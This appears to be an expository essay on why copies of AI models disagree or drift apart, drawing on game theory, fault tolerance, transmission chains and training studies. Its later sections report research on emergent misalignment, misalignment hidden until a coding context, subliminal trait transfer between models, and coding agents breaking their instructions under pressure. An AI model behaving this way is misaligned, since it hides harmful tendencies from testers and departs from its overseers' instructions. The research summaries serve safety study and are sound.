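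Neither result applies to values. Another agent's estimate can change a belief because it is evidence about the world. Suppose two copies agree that a drug has a 30% chance of a harmful side effect, but only one would take the risk. The other's refusal is not new evidence about the drug, so it gives the first copy no reason to change its choice. The exception is a system whose goal refers to a fact, such as what its developer intended. Two copies can disagree about that intention, and exchanging evidence can then resolve what looks like a conflict of values.

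### Whether the theorem applies to language models

Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to language models because they have no beliefs of the kind it requires. Two instances with the same weights and prompt have seen the same evidence, so any difference between their answers comes only from sampling the same distribution, which he calls pseudo-disagreement. When two separately trained models disagree, he attributes it to how their makers built them rather than to any private observation. He concludes that neither kind of disagreement gives anyone a reason to change their beliefs about the world.

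The argument is convincing for instances with identical inputs, and it fits the finding that near-ties and random sampling explain much of their variation. It is weaker for instances that have read different sensors or documents, because they have private evidence. Whether their outputs count as beliefs is again the dispute about interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted a model's answers from a single hidden degree of belief, which suggests that the comparison is at least useful for capable models.

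Konigsberg's conclusion is also too strong for copies that have seen the same evidence. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization changes a model's wrong answers more often than its right ones. At the rates they measured for one 4-bit copy, an original that is wrong on 40% of all questions would be wrong on about 64% of those where the two versions disagree. So disagreement is evidence that the original's answer is wrong, even though neither version has seen anything the other hasn't.

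### Messages that may not arrive

Aumann's theorem requires common knowledge, and an unreliable channel can't create it. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1970s as the two generals problem. Two generals will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but then needs to know that it arrived, and so on.

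No number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange of messages did, and take the shortest one. The sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived and so attacks either way. The receiver must then attack even if it doesn't arrive, or the generals might not act together. The last message is therefore unnecessary, so the exchange wasn't the shortest. In practice, the generals can make failure as unlikely as they want by sending many messengers. If they send ten, each with an independent 10% chance of being captured, the chance that the enemy captures them all is one in ten billion.

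Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows that even a tiny risk of losing a message can prevent rational agents from coordinating. Two players each choose A or B. Both do best if they both choose A in normal conditions, which hold more than half the time, and both choose B in special conditions. A player who chooses B alone loses more than each player could have gained by coordinating. Only the first player sees which conditions hold. If they are special, the first player's computer automatically sends a message, the second player's computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost.

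Suppose the first player's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message went missing, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the reply went missing, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that the second player heard nothing is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is slightly more than half. A second player who has heard nothing will assume that conditions are normal and choose A. The first player would therefore probably be alone in choosing B, and chooses A as well. The same calculation then applies to a second player who has received one message but no further confirmation, and to every later stage. As long as the first player chooses A in normal conditions, both choose A however many messages get through.

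Fewer confirmations can help the players coordinate. If the computers send a single message with no replies, the second player can choose B whenever the message arrives. Suppose the message has a 1% risk of being lost, coordinating gains a player 1, and choosing B alone loses 2. The first player's expected gain from choosing B in special conditions is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97.

These results are more about acting together than about beliefs. In the pipeline example, each copy needs to receive the other's reading only once for both to give a leak a probability of 0.5. That probability stays the same whether or not either copy knows that its own last message arrived. The lack of common knowledge matters when the copies have to act together, such as by closing two valves at the same moment.

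### Members that send conflicting reports

A faulty copy can do more harm than a missing message, because it may send different messages to different members of a group. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease called this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982, and engineers now call such failures Byzantine faults. They can occur without malice. For example, a worn sensor may put out a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, and one computer may then read it as 0 while another reads it as 1.

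Three members can't cope with one Byzantine fault, even if every message arrives. Suppose a commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat. The first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but the second reports having received "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the first should obey the commander and attack. But the commander may be the liar and have sent each lieutenant a different order. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so he attacks in both. By the same reasoning, when the commander is the liar, the second lieutenant obeys the order to retreat, and the two honest members act differently.

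A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others which order it received, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the honest ones still have two correct versions out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are honest and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice. In general, a group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones when messages are unsigned, or four members for one fault and seven for two. With signatures that nobody can forge, three members can handle one fault, because a lieutenant can prove what the commander sent.

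Copies that share sensor readings can run this procedure once for each reading. The honest copies then have identical lists and calculate the same probability from them. The procedure makes the honest copies agree, but it leaves the faulty member's reading on the list, and that reading may be wrong. The count also assumes that at most f members fail, but a single misleading image can make every copy with the same weights fail at once.

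### Garbled bits and lost meaning

Engineers have a nearly complete solution for noise that changes the bits of a message. A repetition code makes errors rarer, but each further reduction requires more copies. In 1948, Claude Shannon proved that such a sacrifice of speed isn't necessary. Every noisy channel has a capacity, and at any rate below it, a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone wants. Above capacity, no code can do this. For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p, the capacity per transmitted bit is

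C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With p = 1%, C is about 0.92. A good code can send 1,000 bits of data almost without error using about 1,090 transmitted bits, or slightly more, whereas sending each bit three times takes 3,000 and still leaves some errors. Even with p = 20%, the error rate of the pipeline sensors, C is about 0.28. The most efficient codes work on long blocks of data, which adds to the delay between distant copies.

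Computers also calculate a short number, called a checksum, from a message's contents and send it with the message. If the receiver calculates a different number, the message has changed on the way. With these methods, two copies can exchange a file over a poor connection and be almost certain that every bit is right.

Checksums do not protect the meaning of a text when one copy summarises or rephrases it for another. Suppose a report says that a leak is "possible but unlikely", and a copy shortens this to "possible leak". The software calculates the checksum from the shortened text, so the message passes the check even though it no longer says the leak is unlikely. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that standard systems of agents, which are language models that work through tools and messages, have no step for the receiver to check that it has understood what the sender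 meant.

### Passing a text along a chain

Researchers measure the loss of meaning with transmission chains, in which one instance rewrites a text and passes it to the next, which sees only the new version. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks, which were to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Software scored each version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

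The team wanted to know whether chains that began with different texts would move towards the same point, which they called an attractor. They fitted a line that predicts a score at the end of a chain from the score at the start:

final = I + s × initial.

If s lies between −1 and 1, each further chain brings the result closer to the attractor, which is at I/(1 − s) and has a strength of 1 − s. With I = 9 and s = 0.25, for instance, the attractor is at 12, and a text with a difficulty of 20 would fall to 14 after one chain and to 12.5 after two.

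Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this measure. Attraction was strongest for toxicity, which soon fell almost to zero. Attraction was also stronger when the instances had more freedom. Texts changed most when the task was to continue them and least when it was to rephrase them. The first step poorly predicted the later ones. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced the less toxic text at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

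In later experiments that tracked facts, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025, *LLM as a Broken Telephone*) had models with 7 to 9 billion weights translate English texts into other languages and back, up to 100 times. One text was a news item about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, the text stated that a bus was fined. After 100, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion.

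Two 2026 studies used newer or more varied models. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word article with 26 marked details and told each instance to share the important parts with the next. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote work briefs containing twelve facts and told each instance to reissue the complete brief. He compared a strong commercial model with a small one with 1.5 billion weights, in five formats ranging from free prose to strict lists.

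| Experiment | Task | Length of chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues, four intermediate languages | Translate there and back | 10 rounds | Factuality score of 0.05 out of 1 |
| The same | Translate there and back | 100 rounds | Factuality score of 0.04 out of 1 |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Share the important parts | 100 steps | 34% of details kept |
| Zeng, strong model | Reissue the whole brief | 6 steps | At least 97% of facts kept |
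| Zeng, small model | Reissue the whole brief | 6 steps | 61 to 82% of facts kept |

The scores aren't directly comparable, but the instructions probably explain much of the contrast, because an instance told to pick out the important parts is supposed to leave things out. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which about nine details survived indefinitely. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. He attributes such collapses to weak models or to tasks that transform the content. His strong model lost almost nothing, even when each instance had to analyse the brief before passing it on. Recall was perfect after six steps when instances were also told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word.

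Random sampling also adds to the drift. When Mohamed and colleagues set the sampling temperature almost to zero, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* compares a chain of messages to a chaotic system, in which a tiny error grows at every step. The experiments give little support for this. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along chains of the small model. The wrong name was still there at the end of 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format, but it didn't noticeably damage the other facts. Nothing in the brief revealed the right name, so no instance could have corrected the error.

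Noise can remove from a message the details that a receiving copy needs to decide how far to trust a claim. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that names and the main story survived, while hedges, quotations and sources tended to be lost. Texts that began with different degrees of certainty all moved towards moderate confidence. A confident report and a doubtful one would therefore come to read alike, and copies that relied on them might agree for no good reason. The human readers in the study rated the final versions as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

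### Drift towards the prior

A result on iterated learning, from the study of language evolution, predicts where such a chain should end up. Perez and colleagues cite Griffiths and Kalish (2007), who studied chains of Bayesian learners that share a prior. Each learner updates that prior on data from the previous learner, samples a hypothesis from its posterior, and produces new data for the next. After enough steps, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever the first learner knew.

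To see why, suppose one learner's hypothesis h already follows the prior P(h). Its data d then appear with their overall probability P(d), and the next learner's hypothesis h′ has the probability

Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′),

where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself at each step. If any hypothesis could produce any of the data, the chain also approaches the prior from every other starting point.

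Suppose every copy in a chain gives a leak a prior probability of 10%, and each passes on one word, "leak" or "fine", which comes out wrong 20% of the time. Each copy after the first updates on the word it receives, then draws its conclusion at random according to the posterior probabilities. If the first copy has seen a leak and is certain of it, the second concludes that there is a leak only 25% of the time, the third 13% and the fourth 10%. If the first copy is certain that there is no leak, the chain also approaches 10%, from below. This happens because each copy applies the prior again, while the original observation enters only once. The observation is lost even faster if each copy picks the more probable hypothesis. The second copy's posterior for a leak is only 31% even when it hears "leak", so it always concludes that there is none.

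In this model, copies with the same prior drift the same way. Passing messages along can make two chains of copies lose the same evidence, but it doesn't drive the chains apart over time. Agreement at the ends of two long chains may therefore reflect only what the copies believed beforehand. *Searching for Structure* (2024) tests the related idea that transmission can turn weak biases into strong effects, using language models that learn invented languages from one another.

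Language models fit the theory only roughly. Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that the models have priors in the human sense, and their attractors describe properties of a text, such as its length, whereas the theory describes hypotheses. In an exception to a shared drift, the positivity scores for each of two Llama models gathered around two separate values, so copies of one model could end up with different scores. Different models often had different attractors too.

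### Going back to the source

Chains of agents lose the original evidence because later members cannot see it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes the loss with a formula. If a vote leans towards the truth by an amount μ and each step preserves a fraction γ of that lean, then γᴸμ is left after L steps. With γ = 0.9, 53% of the lean remains after six steps and 35% after ten. A longer chain helps only if its members add new evidence, for example by looking something up. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that missing access to the source may explain why advertising copy drifted from a technical report in a chain of three agents.

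Access to the evidence can also dampen a bad influence. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three agents judged the same official evidence in turn, and each later agent also saw its predecessor's verdict and reason. Outside comments shown only to the first agent shifted its judgement by 0.171 on the study's scale. The shift was 0.105 for the second agent and 0.078 for the third, 54% less than for the first. The influence faded less when all three agents could read the comments.

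*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models in chains where each agent leaves a note for its successor, using artificial worlds where the researchers knew what each note should contain. A chain of eight agents got only as far as a single agent had after about four lives. Most of this loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. The limited length of the notes caused some of it, and replacing the agent caused none. When the writer could also read the full record, the same kind of note recovered most of the loss. Two copies of one model can therefore start work with different beliefs if one has a note based on the record and the other has a note based on earlier notes.

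## How far do copies drift when they learn apart?

Copies of a model that keep learning separately can drift apart in their weights or in their context. When a hospital fine-tunes its copy, the weights change, and the difference remains after a restart. An agent that spends a week on one software project has a context filled with that project's files, comments and earlier decisions, and any drift they cause lasts only as long as the context or the notes saved from it.

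### One bit at the start

Copies can drift apart even if they learn from the same data. The experiments on defective chips suggested that training enlarges any small difference between two sets of weights, and an older study had isolated this effect. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network to sort small pictures into ten classes. They then repeated the training with the same random choices but changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the 50,000 training pictures, 2.33 points after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, both networks were right about 90% of the time.

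Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness. The table shows how much accuracy varied between runs and how often two trained networks gave different answers.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test pictures on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All the starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training pictures | 0.25 | 10.6% |
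| Unrepeatable arithmetic on the GPU | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

A change to one bit had almost the same effect as an entirely new start. The reason lies in the shape of the loss surface. If two copies differ by a small gap δ in one weight, a training step changes the gap to roughly

δ′ = (1 − ηh) δ,

where η is the step size and h is the curvature of the loss at that point. In a bowl h is positive, and steps that aren't too large shrink the gap. On a ridge h is negative, so the gap grows. With η = 0.1 and h = −1 it grows by 10% a step, and a gap of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 0.005 after about 170 steps. The image network took about 98 steps for each pass through its data, so at that rate the gap would be as large as a typical weight before the end of the second pass.

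A linear model has no hidden layers between input and output, and its loss surface is shaped like a single bowl. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in such models, the trained copies made exactly the same predictions on every test picture. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

The networks were still wrong on many of the same pictures. If two networks were each wrong on 10% of the pictures and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 19%, but the actual figure was under 11%. Much of the remaining difference was due to chance. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of 20 picture networks and compared the result with the average of another 20, the two groups disagreed on only 2.0% of the pictures. On handwritten digits, where the networks were right more than 99% of the time, changing one bit led to disagreement on 0.3% of the test.

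### Fifty language models

Language models behave similarly when trained from scratch with different seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every model trained on the same English documents for 143,000 steps. The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the data.

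Overall accuracy was similar across seeds, and the models went through the same phases at about the same time. They began to answer better than chance after about 1,000 steps, whatever their size or seed. At the end of training, their internal representations of grammar and meaning were also similar.

Individual answers were much less stable. Agreement between seeds, corrected for chance by Cohen's kappa, peaked at about 0.7 early in training, fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular options, chance gives 25% agreement, so a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% agreement. Two models with nearly the same score would choose different answers to more than a third of the questions. These models were small and often wrong, and uncertain answers change most easily.

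Two of the fifty runs stood out. Both were of the largest size, had sudden spikes in their loss, and ended with unusual accuracy. A developer who trains a single model can't easily tell whether it is a similar exception.

Van der Wal and colleagues ran a set of tests for gender bias, such as how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence, which was the closest they came to measuring values. The results varied widely between seeds, but the team suspects that this reflects unreliable tests, some of them very short, more than real differences in bias. The fifty runs therefore don't show whether a seed can change a model's values.

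### When copies can be averaged

Another way to measure how far two copies have drifted is to average their weights and see whether the result still works. For two sets of weights w₁ and w₂, one can test every mixture

w(α) = (1 − α) w₁ + α w₂, for α from 0 to 1.

If the loss stays low along the straight line between the two copies' weights, the copies lie in the same valley of the loss surface, which researchers call linear mode connectivity. If the loss rises partway, a ridge separates them.

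Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even if the networks compute exactly the same thing. For example, a tiny network might have two hidden units, each of which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In one copy, the first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the output adds the units' results to give |x|, the size of x without its sign. The other copy has the two units swapped and still gives |x|. Averaging the two copies' weights cancels x and −x in both units, so the new network outputs 0 for every input. Two networks that start from different random weights will usually have arranged their units differently, so a plain average of them tends to be useless.

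A shared start makes averaging much more likely to succeed. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues showed in 2020 that if copies of an image network share a small first part of their training and then separate, they usually remain connected at the end, even though they saw the remaining data in different orders. For the same reason, developers can often average several models fine-tuned from one pretrained model.

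Copies that can be averaged may still give different answers. Summers and Dinneen also trained their networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and introduced randomness only afterwards. The accuracy of the finished networks varied nearly as much as if the randomness had been present from the start, and the variation fell gradually as the randomness was introduced later. A shared valley seems wide enough to hold many networks that disagree about particular pictures.

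### Training apart and merging

Federated learning lets several sites train one model without sharing their data. Hospitals, for example, might each train a copy on their own patients' records and send only the weights to a central server. The server averages the weights and sends the result back, and the cycle repeats. Between rounds of averaging, the copies drift apart because each adapts to its local patients. Averaging removes the differences between the copies, but the drift can still affect the model they share.

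Suppose the model has a single weight w. One site's data favour w = 0 weakly, with a loss of ½w², and the other's favour w = 10 strongly, with a loss of ½ × 9(w − 10)². Training on all the data together would settle at w = 9. If each site takes K steps of size 0.1 before a merge, the shared weight settles at

w = 10 c₂ / (c₁ + c₂), with c₁ = 1 − 0.9ᴷ and c₂ = 1 − 0.1ᴷ.

With K = 1 this gives 9, the same as joint training. With K = 10 it gives about 6.1, and as K grows it approaches 5. The longer the sites train alone, the closer each gets to its own best value, and the average doesn't reflect how strongly each site's data supported that value. Merging more often reduces the error but requires sending the weights more often. If the sites have similar data, their training changes the weights in nearly the same direction, so they can train apart for longer.

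### Narrow training with broad effects

Different random seeds mostly change individual answers, but separate fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves in many situations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes recommended violence or argued that AI should get rid of humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what the developers intended.

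The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions selected because the results were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models, each with two random seeds, and trained the same models on secure code for comparison.

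The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described a confrontation with a gun. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the models scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

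| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant shift with either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein count three of the models in the table as misaligned on one seed only, but all the shifts point the same way, so part of the contrast between seeds depends on the significance threshold. The shifts still varied a good deal in size, and two copies of Llama that learned from the same examples ended up about a point apart.

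In most cases, the models had almost finished learning to write insecure code before their wider behaviour changed. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% of its final skill after 8 of 40 steps, when its alignment score was still normal. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore attribute emergent misalignment to training for too long, and think developers can often avoid it by stopping early.

### Which training data cause the shift

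Insecure code may be an unusually weak cause of broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds for each field. Every set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of questions from other fields, respectively.

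Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on 13 training sets. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the possible worsening that actually happened. A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, gives 0.5. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Two models from one company, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, were almost level at 0.217 and 0.220.

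Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. The training data may explain some of the conflict. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models with at most 70 billion weights. On average, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, while 18% of answers were misaligned after training on wrong financial advice. A study that uses only insecure code could easily miss that smaller models are susceptible.

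The extreme values in this comparison also call for some caution. Ministral lost nearly 7 points of accuracy on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B may have looked stable because the training method changed too little of it. Domingues and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, but many parts of this model received no addition.

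Copies with the same overall score can behave differently. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's questions. In 68% of these pairs, Δ differed by more than 0.20 for at least one behaviour, most often deception. They trained each combination of model and data only once, so their results can't separate the effect of the data from that of the seed.

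The route training takes seems to matter less than what the model learns. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They varied the step size in several ways, hoping that some runs would learn the advice without the broader misconduct, but none clearly showed less of it at the same training loss. In most of their tests, misalignment increased as the model learned its narrow task more thoroughly. The seed experiments showed that training exaggerates accidental differences between weights, but these runs reached much the same disposition even though their final weights presumably differed.

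### Hidden and reversible changes

Emergent misalignment is a change of value by the behavioural definition, because it affects choices across many unrelated situations and stays in the weights. But the change is one of tendency, since even the altered models gave acceptable answers to most questions in many of these tests.

The change can also appear only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1 then appeared normal in standard tests, but gave misaligned answers when an instruction in the context suggested a coding task. This happened more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. Two copies restarted with a clean context may therefore behave alike even though their weights differ, so a tester has to try them in the contexts where they will work.

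Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found a direction in its internal state that was active in all the misaligned models and corresponded to text about morally dubious or toxic characters. Pushing the original model along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing the misaligned models the other way made them behave better. On this account, training on wrong advice strengthens a character that the model had already learned to imitate from its earlier training text. Since copies of one model contain the same character, separate training on different subjects can push them in the same direction.

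The change was also easy to undo. After training on about 200 harmless examples, a model that had learned from insecure code showed no misalignment in the tests. A change in weights lasts only until further training, so two sites that repeatedly fine-tune their copies could make them diverge and converge again.

### Traits in unrelated data

Copies often also learn from each other's writing. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, a teacher model that has been given a preference for, say, cats writes thousands of number sequences, and software removes anything that isn't a number. A student model trained on the sequences then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before.

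Cloud and colleagues explained this by the common starting weights of teacher and student. Suppose both start from weights θ, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. Its outputs have changed by about JΔ, where J is a table of how each output responds to each weight. A student that starts at θ and takes a small step to imitate those outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

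Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap between the student's step and Δ can't be negative, whatever the text is about. The student is pulled in the teacher's direction and may pick up the preference too. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step need not overlap with Δ at all. The calculation holds only for small changes, and even a positive overlap doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up a particular trait.

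Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure between two model families. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. Transfer isn't reliable even when teacher and student belong to the same family. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found it strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral.

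### How much the common start matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the role of the common start directly. They used small models from the PolyPythias collection, which let them vary the starting weights and the order of the data separately. The collection's variants that were meant to differ in starting weights did not, so the team trained two replacements. They compared each student's preference for the teacher's animal with that of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that scored higher than every control, and the typical gain among those students.

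| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, more often than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights. But the typical gain fell from 35 points to less than one. In a second family of models, sharing the starting weights made less difference. The median gain was 9.6 points for the same model, 2.1 with the same starting weights but different training text, and 3.4 with the same text but different starting weights.

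These results count against the stronger claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must start from the same weights. They also fit an explanation that doesn't require the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only how often each number appeared in the teacher's text. In the PolyPythias models, these still passed on 40 to 92% of the preference. The frequency of certain numbers is apparently associated with the animal, and models trained on similar text may have learned similar associations.

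A common start mattered much less when students learned from more than the teacher's text. In another experiment, each student generated its own continuations of ordinary documents and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Preferences then passed between models with different starts about as well as between copies of the same one. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of these probabilities, transfer fell sharply, which suggests that much of the signal was not very subliminal.

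Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, regard the effect as fragile. In their experiments with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, it was strongest at an intermediate size of the LoRA addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. The preference also depended on context. One student was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's standard instructions. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under those instructions, but in only 12.9% without them and 19.9% when the instructions called it ChatGPT.

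The weights of copies that learn apart still drift, but their common origin makes the copies unusually easy to influence by training them on each other's output. If one copy picks up a bad habit and a developer trains another on its text, the second may pick up the habit too, even if the developer removes every mention of it. This is less likely between models from different companies, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between them when the text covers a broad range of subjects.

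### Drift during a task

An agent can also drift from its instructions while its weights stay fixed. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models 12 programming tasks in sequence and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction required the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the instruction, ranging from a colleague's casual suggestion to a notice about legal penalties. The team randomised the task order and ran each version ten times per model.

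GPT-5 mini at first obeyed the instruction to skip the check. When comments urged more security, it broke the instruction in a growing share of runs, and in all ten by the ninth task. It mostly kept following the opposite instruction, to keep the check, under pressure. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 likewise stopped following an instruction to export personal data without anonymising it when comments appealed to privacy, but almost never stopped following an instruction to protect the data. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes exported unprotected data when comments praised the usefulness of complete records.

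These agents tended to drift towards values they already seemed to have. An earlier study by Rauno Arike and colleagues also found that agents were more likely to abandon goals that conflicted with their values. This would limit how far copies of one model diverge, since their shared training pulls them all in the same direction. Whether the drift is harmful depends on the instruction. Many people would prefer an agent that refuses to export private data, but anyone who can add comments to the code could exploit the same tendency.

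But copies with identical weights didn't always behave alike under the same instruction. In the tests of efficiency against security, one of the ten runs of Grok Code Fast 1 broke its instruction at every task, while the other nine never did. The runs differed in random sampling, task order and the particular comments, and the study doesn't show which of these was responsible. It also can't fully separate the effect of a longer context from that of repeated pressure. Even a new instance may drift in the same way if the comments are still in the code.

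### Separate memories

Saved notes can turn such accidents into lasting differences, as in a simple mathematical model called Pólya's urn. Suppose two instances handle borderline expense claims, and each starts with one note of an approval and one of a refusal. For every new claim, an instance picks one of its notes at random, repeats that decision and saves it as another note. After n claims, every number of new approvals from 0 to n is equally likely. Each instance eventually settles on its own approval rate, and the two rates differ by about 33 percentage points on average, even though the instances started with the same weights and followed the same rule.

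Early decisions matter most because each one makes up a large share of a short list of precedents. If both instances start with 50 notes of each kind, they usually settle within about 5 percentage points of 50%. A strong tendency in the weights or a clear written policy steadies them in a similar way. Real agents read many notes at once and can reject a bad precedent, so they should drift less than in the urn model when the right answer is clear.

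Clearing both memories restores the original behaviour but also erases everything useful the copies have learned. If the copies share one list of notes, they stop drifting apart, but an unlucky early decision affects them all. The difference becomes harder to remove if a developer fine-tunes each copy on its own past decisions, because the habits then move from the notes into the weights.

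## Do separately written programs in different languages disagree?

Unlike copies of one model, which start from the same weights even if they then learn separately, programs written by separate teams may share only a specification. These programs agree on most inputs because good programs are nearly always right. But they fail on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, and writing them in different languages seems to reduce these shared failures only slightly.

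### The hope behind N-version programming

In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in the hope that teams independently writing their own versions of a program would make different mistakes. Engineers already protected hardware by running three identical units and taking a vote, which works because worn parts rarely break at the same moment. But if all three units run the same program, a vote can't correct a mistake in it.

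If versions fail independently, a majority vote among three of them helps as much as it does for a bit stored three times. When each version fails on 1,000 of every million inputs, the majority is wrong on only about three.

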